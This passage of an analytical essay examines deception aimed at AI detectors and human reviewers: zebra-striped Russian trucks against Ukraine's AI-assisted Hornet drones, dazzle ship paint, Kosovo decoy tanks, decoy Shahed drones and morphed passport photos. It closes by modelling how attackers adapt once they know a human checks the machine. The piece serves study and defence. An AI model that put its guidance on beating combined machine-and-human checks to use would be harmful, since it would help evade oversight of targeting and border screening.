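In *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of the First Corps Azov, a Ukrainian unit that uses the drones, explains that they can also recognise a type of target and attack it without the operator. This lets the unit launch several at once. The officer first said that a person "usually" makes the final decision, and then that the unit's policy leaves it exclusively to the operator. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology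 initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

Outsiders can't easily check this. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says the Hornet can select a truck even without a connection to its pilot, but that AI's exact role remains unclear. Modern Ghana's *Ukraine: How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), another France 24 repost, quotes him. The manufacturer declined to comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not reply.

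The strikes reach far behind the front. The Azov officer puts the range of a standard Hornet at 50 km and says that units modify their drones to reach up to 250 km. Shumlianskyi mentions recorded Hornet flights up to 160 km from the front, and France 24 found that nine of 13 published strike videos were filmed more than 80 km behind it. At such distances, the person watching the drone's video is likely the only Ukrainian who sees the truck.

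### Whether stripes should work

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint may be more effective than many people realise. His explanation is the same as Scharre's for the Marines. He says the stripes push the trucks "out of distribution", so they no longer look like the pictures the classifier was trained on.

Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, agrees that patterns missing from the training data would affect the detector. He adds that armies have a good reason to keep their detectors narrow, because one trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses. A developer who wants the detector to recognise a military truck under any paint must therefore also keep it from flagging civilian trucks. RFE/RL reports that the Hornets hunt on roads used by both military and civilian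 vehicles.

An earlier Russian trick gives this view some support. In 2023, Russia covered the wings of some of its bombers with tyres. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. But she gave no figures, and paint leaves a truck's outline visible.

Laboratory results on unoptimised patterns are mixed. Large squares of random noise considerably weakened Adhikari and colleagues' aircraft detector, but in Wang and colleagues' simulations, random camouflage clothing seldom hid its wearer, unlike their computed design. Russian painters could presumably do better by computing a pattern against a similar detector, but nothing in the photographs or reports suggests they did.

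Some people expect the stripes to fail. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June, "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as." UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports the statement without any figures. A commander would be unlikely to say publicly that the enemy's camouflage works. Even if the stripes do fool the software, his prediction could still be right because his operators may find trucks by eye. A Russian blogger quoted by France 24 also thought the paint unlikely to affect modern algorithms. His view is stronger evidence than Kolesnyk's because he had no obvious reason to belittle the paint.

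Thermal cameras are another reason for doubt, since paint does not hide a hot engine. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence research institute, told France 24 that the result depends on how a drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the heat a truck gives off. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, thinks the stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat.

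This objection may matter little for the Hornet. Shumlianskyi reports that the drone carries two daytime cameras, and that a thermal camera appeared only as an experiment in early spring 2026. The stripes therefore target roughly the right kind of sensor, at least until Ukraine fits thermal cameras more widely. Ukraine has reason to do so however the trucks are painted, because thermal cameras would also let the drones hunt at night.

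### How long a paint job lasts

Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would need to retrain its classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, but Russia could then change the paint and Ukraine would have to retrain it again. RFE/RL suggests that the swirling pattern could be such a change, but it probably appeared too soon to be a response to retraining. Newdick had pictures of both patterns by 1 June, within days of the first reports. Different units may simply have painted their trucks differently.

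Ukraine might not have to wait for thousands of photographs of striped trucks. Newdick notes that developers can train these systems quickly in a digital environment, where software could add stripes to pictures of ordinary trucks. Repainting a truck is cheap, but Russia has to repaint each one, while Ukraine can copy a retrained model to every drone.

Retraining a network on one pattern may not help against the next. If it only learns that zebra stripes can mean a truck, a swirl may still fool it. Moore warned that programmers could spend a lot of time on one disguise and gain little once a new one appeared. Developers could instead train the network on trucks painted in thousands of random patterns, so that it has to rely on shape, size and shadow rather than paint. Newdick considers it unclear how hard it would be to overcome an unlimited supply of patterns, and no public test on these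 trucks answers the question.

Ukraine could also train drones to look for the stripes. As Newdick points out, nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so any striped vehicle would be presumed hostile, and the paint would be worse than no paint. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. An operator who checks each target would catch most of these mistakes, but a drone attacking on its own would have no one to catch them.

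### No hit rates

Neither side appears to have published figures on whether striped trucks survive more often than plain ones. There is also no public confirmation that Ukraine has retrained its models on the stripes or trained drones to seek them out. Brave1's spokesman said Ukraine is continuously adapting to new Russian camouflage but would not discuss specifics. On 9 June, the Azov officer told Altman that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet, but he was talking about all of Russia's efforts, including nets and men with shotguns posted every 50 metres along important roads.

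Later reports add little evidence about whether the paint works. In July, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, repeated that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data but gave no battlefield results. NDTV cites about 150 geolocated strikes on Russian vehicles since early May, and ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts, lists 118 attacks on Russian logistics in the Zaporizhzhia region alone. To judge the paint, one would also need to know how many striped and plain trucks were on the roads and how many of each the drones hit.

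Strike videos can't fill this gap. Ukrainian units publish successful attacks, so the videos leave out trucks that a drone flew past without recognising. Footage of a burning striped truck would show that the paint doesn't always work, but not whether it made the truck less likely to be hit than a plain green one.

### Whether anyone looks

A person can easily see through the stripes, as Humphreys says, and through most of the Marines' tricks. Newdick thinks the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the trucks, even through a camera, because striped trucks are far more conspicuous than ordinary ones. He assumes that the Russians want to avoid detection while a drone searches on its own, not in the last moments of an attack. Once an operator has picked out a truck, bold stripes might even help the software follow it.

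The Hornet's operator is better placed than the reviewer in RAND's scenario, who received only flagged images, because the operator has the video and can notice a truck that the software has not marked. However, at a cruising speed of 100 to 120 km/h, the drone covers the last 300 to 500 metres to a parked truck in 9 to 18 seconds. An operator with one screen may easily spot an unmarked truck in that time, but one supervising several drones will tend to look where the software has put a marker.

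Suppose, for example, that the software flags 90% of plain trucks but only 30% of striped ones, and that the operator spots some of the trucks it misses.

| Share of unflagged trucks the operator spots | Plain trucks found | Striped trucks found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% |
| A quarter | 92.5% | 47.5% |
| Half | 95% | 65% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The table assumes that plain and striped trucks are equally easy for the operator to spot. On that assumption, the paint still helps a good deal when the operator catches half of what the software misses, which makes Newdick's condition seem too strict. But the stripes are conspicuous, and an attentive operator could notice them more often. If the operator notices half of the unflagged plain trucks and 90% of the unflagged striped ones, the drones find 95% of the plain trucks and 93% of the striped ones, and the paint is nearly useless.

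Squad X had a different weakness. It was meant to alert soldiers to people they had not noticed, so when the detector missed a Marine, it gave nobody a reason to look. The Marines giggling under the box were obvious to Root because he was watching the test, but a squad that trusted the detector to watch a street might have been looking elsewhere.

Russia could make the stripes more useful by jamming the drone's video link so that the operator cannot see them. If the link is cut before the operator has chosen a target, the drone must either give up the attack or choose a truck by itself. Ukraine's stated policy requires it to give up. A commander who let drones choose their own targets to keep the strikes going under heavy jamming would be relying on software alone, which is when the paint works best.

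## Deception that works on people as well as machines

Most of the attacks described so far were designed to fool software, and most of them did not fool people. But armies and criminals have been deceiving people for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results. In 1917, the British navy began painting ships in bold geometric patterns, similar to the stripes on the Russian trucks, to mislead enemy submarine crews.

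### Ships painted to disguise their course

Norman Wilkinson, the artist who ran the British programme, tried to make submariners misjudge a ship's size and course, because no paint can hide a ship at sea in all weathers. Torpedoes of the time travelled at about 35 knots, so a ship could move hundreds of metres before one reached it. Submariners had to aim ahead of the ship, and would miss if they misjudged its course.

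About 4,000 merchant ships and more than 400 warships received this "dazzle" paint. After the war, the British found no clear evidence that it had ever confused the enemy. The Americans celebrated that only 1% of their painted ships had been sunk, but did not compare them with unpainted ones.

In 1919, Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the earliest known experiment to measure how much painted patterns mislead people about a ship's heading. Six observers looked through a periscope at model ships in 12 patterns and turned a dial to show which way each ship seemed to be heading. Blodgett reported errors of up to about 60° for the painted ships and almost none for plain ones.

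Meese and Strong (2025) argue in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on* that the paint contributed little to these errors. They found arithmetic mistakes in the thesis and discarded 40 of its 288 results. Blodgett had also averaged the size of the errors, ignoring their direction. If one observer is 20° off to the left and another is 20° off to the right, this method gives an error of 20°, although they are right on average.

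Meese and Strong separated two biases in the remaining data. People tend to see a distant ship as sailing parallel to the horizon, whatever its paint, because they have little else to go on. A pattern that shrinks towards the bow also makes the bow look farther away. If the ship is heading towards the observer, both biases turn it away, so they add up. If it is heading away, they work against each other. The average errors in the two cases were 31.4° and 18.0°:

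horizon + paint = 31.4°

horizon − paint = 18.0°

This gives 24.7° for the horizon and 6.7° for the paint.

Blodgett claimed that people judged the headings of plain ships almost perfectly. Meese and Strong tested this by editing six of the thesis photographs to make the ships grey and showing both versions to 16 people. The horizon bias was 19.4° with or without the pattern, and the pattern made the bow appear turned only about 3° further away.

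*Dazzle camouflage* (Lovell, Sharman and Meese, 2024) had already reported much the same result, using a computer model of the liner Mauretania. A pattern of regular circles shifted the ship's apparent course by about 10°, compared with 3.6° for plain grey, but the Mauretania's real wartime pattern shifted it barely more than grey did. The horizon bias was at least three times as large as the effect of any pattern, and it was largest for the grey ship. In simulated attacks, torpedoes hit about equally often regardless of how the ship was painted.

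A rough calculation shows why an error of 7° protects a ship so little. Suppose a ship 150 metres long is travelling at 22.5 knots, side-on to a submarine 750 metres away. A submariner who misjudges its course by 7° but gets everything else right will send the torpedo only about 5 metres off centre. If the ship is heading 45° away from the submarine, the same mistake puts the torpedo more than 90 metres off, enough to miss. But the horizon bias already makes such a ship look more side-on than it is, so paint that makes the bow look turned away corrects part of the submariner's error.

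Lovell and colleagues found that dazzle patterns shifted a ship's apparent course just as much for participants with more sailing experience, although these participants had a weaker horizon bias. The simulations suggest that dazzle may have worked only for fast ships facing observers with a weak horizon bias, who were probably the more skilled ones. This result is tentative because the study had only 16 participants, who judged still pictures, whereas wartime submariners could track a ship over time and look up its true length in a book.

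### Dummy tanks in Kosovo

Dazzle paint misled people slightly about a real ship's course, whereas a decoy has to persuade them that a target exists. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslav forces in Kosovo for 11 weeks, and a human was in the loop for every strike because pilots had to identify a target positively before attacking it. But the pilots generally stayed at medium altitude to avoid air defences, and there was often heavy cloud. The Yugoslav army hid its vehicles under trees and in villages, and put out decoys.

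After the war, NATO investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The table gives its findings, as reported in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999).

| Finding | Strikes |
|---|---|
| Wreck found at the site | 26 |
| Hit validated by other evidence | 67 |
| Second report of the same hit | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

The pilots are known to have hit nine decoys, and the official count of decoys hit for all types of target was only 25, but any of the 60 unconfirmed strikes could also have hit one. Leaving out the duplicates, decoys took between 9 and 69 of 162 strikes, or 6% to 43%, even if all 93 accepted hits were on real vehicles.

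The tanks NATO counted as hit were probably not all real. NATO accepted a hit if one other source, such as the cockpit video, supported the pilot's report. A dummy that looks like a tank to the pilot will probably look like one on the video too, so the video adds little evidence that the tank was real.

NATO explained the shortage of wrecks by saying the Serbs had removed them, and pointed to tracks where tanks had been dragged away. According to *Disjointed War*, a RAND history of the campaign, a second team of 30 military specialists visited almost all the reported sites and found few wrecks and no drag marks. RAND also doubts that the Yugoslav army removed many wrecks, since it had few vehicles able to move them and was under constant threat from the air.

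Published counts of the vehicles and guns that were hit differ greatly. The table combines figures from *Disjointed War* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*.

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
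| Serb claims | 13 | 6 | 27 |

Newsweek got its figures from the second team's unpublished report. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) states that the report logged 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had called confirmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is close to the US Air Force, says that Newsweek's story "does not hold up". Yugoslavia's own arms-control declarations show only nine fewer tanks in 2000 than in 1999, which supports the lower counts if the declarations were honest.

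The gap between 93 tanks and 14 does not measure how well the dummies worked, because some bombs will have missed real tanks and others will have caused damage that crews could repair on the spot. Dejevsky mentions reports that fake tanks built with logs took more hits than real ones, and that NATO repeatedly bombed a fake bridge. But nobody seems to have counted the dummies that pilots recognised and left alone, so it is impossible to say how often a dummy fooled a pilot who saw it.

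### Unarmed drones over Ukraine

Since 2024, Russia has sent cheap decoys into Ukraine along with its Shahed attack drones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar so strongly that a small drone looks like a much larger one. On radar, the decoys look enough like armed Shaheds that air defenders have to treat them as threats.

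Estimates of the decoys' share of the attacks vary. Maurin cites media reports of 50%. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 drones launched that month, 3,065 of them strike drones, which leaves about 40% decoys. In May 2026, the analyst Clément Molin put the share at 30–40%, according to Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026).

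The share of decoys may now be lower still, because Russia is launching many jet-powered Shaheds. In the last full week of November 2026, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets and neutralised 91% of the other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). About 255 jets and 70 other drones escaped, which implies that Russia launched roughly 1,100 jets and 780 others. Decoys made up at most about 41% of the total, and probably less, because the 780 also included ordinary Shaheds.

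A radar operator can do little to spot decoy drones. "For us, it's just a point on the radar," said Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian air force, in an Associated Press report relayed by Ukrinform. The radar shows a drone's speed, direction and altitude, but not whether it carries a warhead. The operator has the same misleading data as any software connected to the radar, and more training or time wouldn't change that. A camera close to the drone might help, because the decoy's radar-reflecting lens imitates a Shahed only on radar.

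Recognising a decoy is also less useful now that some may be armed. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, a new version of the Gerbera carries a 25 kg warhead. If armed and unarmed versions are both in the air, a defender who identifies a Gerbera still can't safely ignore it. Militarnyi adds that some decoys carry reconnaissance equipment and help Russia locate Ukrainian radars.

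The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires such an interceptor at a decoy loses far more money than the attacker, even if the interceptor hits. Ukraine has responded with cheap interceptors such as the $2,500 Sting drone. At that price, Ukraine can afford to shoot at everything without having to tell decoys from real drones.

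Maurin founded a company that makes decoys and so has a commercial interest in their reputation, but is careful about the evidence. Maurin says that decoys can use up interceptors, but calls their effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin also says that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a signature already identified as fake.

Maurin did observe a deception aimed at people. In January 2025, Ukrainian troops near Pokrovsk did not know whether they or the Russians held a certain trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, Maurin pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, apparently with a prisoner. The deception depended on the Russians paying attention, since they would have given nothing away if they had ignored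 the radio.

### Two faces in one passport photograph

Researchers can measure human error better in passport fraud than in war, because they can test the staff who check passports. In one type of fraud, a wanted person finds an accomplice who looks somewhat similar, and software blends their photographs into one face, called a "morph". The accomplice then uses the morph to apply for a passport. If the passport office accepts the picture, it issues a genuine passport with a photograph that resembles both people, and the wanted person can travel on it.

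*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) explains that morphs are a problem for both face-recognition software and experienced examiners. Forgers retouch the image to remove visible traces of blending, such as a faint second hairline. Printing and scanning the photograph makes detection harder still.

An examiner can look for a morph in the document photograph alone or compare it with a trusted live photograph of the traveller, which should be easier. With the live photograph, border guards were right only 64.7% of the time and face-comparison experts 72.6%, where guessing would give 50%, according to the University of Reading's *Man vs Machine*. They did worse without it. The research involved more than 570 people, including document examiners and identity specialists, according to the university's *The Morphing Attack*.

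These figures combine missed morphs with genuine photographs wrongly called morphs. If the border guards made both mistakes at the same rate, they would miss 35% of morphs and stop 35% of honest travellers, which would be unworkable at any airport. A guard who has to keep the queue moving will presumably accept more photographs than the participants did, and so miss more morphs.

Experience helps somewhat. The most senior document examiners scored about 8 percentage points higher than those at the first level, although this may partly reflect who gets promoted. Practice during the experiment improved accuracy only slightly. In earlier experiments with high-quality morphs, training did not improve performance, and a simple computer model outperformed the participants.

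Software is therefore a strong option for this task, but it doesn't have to replace the examiner. *Man vs Machine* reports that combining the judgments of examiners and detection algorithms can work better than either alone. *Humans Vs. Algorithms*, which simulated a border control, also argues that guards need help from computers. The machine then catches errors that people make, which reverses the usual safeguard.

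### When a second check helps

A combination can outperform both of its parts only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a machine and a person both examine every picture, and either can raise the alarm. This is a generous assumption, since in RAND's scenario the reviewer saw only what the machine had flagged. A disguised target then gets through only if both miss it, and the chance of that is

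share the machine misses × share of those that the person also misses.

If a person and a machine make independent errors, the person is as likely to miss a target the machine missed as any other target. In the worst case, their errors overlap as much as possible, and the weaker checker misses everything the better one misses.

| Machine misses | Person misses | Both miss, independent errors | Both miss, worst case |
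|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 80% | 35% | 28% | 35% |
| 80% | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% |

The top row resembles an attack that works on the machine but hardly at all on people, such as a vivid patch on an aircraft that is still in plain view. The person catches almost every target, and it makes little difference whether the person's errors overlap with the machine's. In the third row, the disguise works on people too. Human review still stops some targets, but about half or more get past both the machine and the person.

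The 35% in the second row is the border guards' error rate, assuming they err equally often on morphs and genuine photographs. Guards paired with a machine this inaccurate would let through between 28% and 35% of the morphs.

Overlap in errors matters most when both checks are good. In the bottom row, where each check misses 10% of targets, the pair misses 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they fail on the same targets. Testing the machine and the person separately would show only that each misses 10%. To find the pair's miss rate, a developer has to test them together on the same disguised targets.

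The errors could also overlap less than chance would predict. If the person is particularly good at spotting what the machine misses, the pair will do better than the figures for independent errors suggest. A patch that draws the person's attention to the aircraft might have this effect.

In the cases above, the observers probably make many of the same errors. A pilot and a cockpit camera see the same dummy from the same direction, and an air-defence operator and a computer receive the same radar echo. Two border guards who each miss 35% of morphs would both miss only about 12% if their errors were independent, but a very good morph will probably fool both. A second person looking at the same picture is therefore likely to help less than one with different evidence, such as a live photograph.

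### An attacker who knows about the reviewer

The calculation so far has treated the attack as fixed, but attackers can choose their methods, and a human check changes which one works best. Suppose an attacker has two options: a pattern optimised against the machine, and a disguise that works less well on the machine but much better on people. The numbers are invented, and the errors are independent.

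| Attack | Machine misses | Person misses | Gets through the machine alone | Gets through both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the machine | 80% | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Aimed at both | 50% | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The attacker's best choice against the machine alone is the first method, which succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender adds a reviewer and the attacker doesn't find out, the success rate falls to 4%. An attacker who does find out will switch to the second method, which succeeds 30% of the time. The reviewer is still well worth having, but a test that used only the first method would understate an informed attacker's success rate by a factor of more than seven.

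Most of the experiments in which people resisted adversarial images tested attacks designed to fool only machines, so their low error rates are weak evidence that people would resist attacks designed to fool a human reviewer as well.

Passport fraud shows this kind of adaptation. In an older version, an accomplice renewed a passport with a photograph of the person who would use it, hoping nobody would notice that it didn't match the picture on file. A morphed photograph is more likely to pass because it resembles both people. Fraudsters can also retouch the visible traces of morphing to fool anyone who inspects the picture closely.

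Designing a deception that works on people does not require a model of the brain. Someone who builds a dummy tank can stand back to see whether it looks like a tank, photograph it from the air, and ask colleagues who don't know whether it is real. Gaziv and colleagues' robust networks provide a way to automate part of this work for digital pictures.

A disguise that has to fool both the machine and a person gives the attacker less freedom than a patch in any colours, and a dummy tank is harder to build than a patch is to print. Some attackers will lack the time or skill, and others won't know that a person will check. Attackers also can't be sure what the reviewer will see. A dummy tank may look real in a photograph but not on a thermal camera, and a morphed photo may be convincing in print until the reviewer compares it with the traveller's face.
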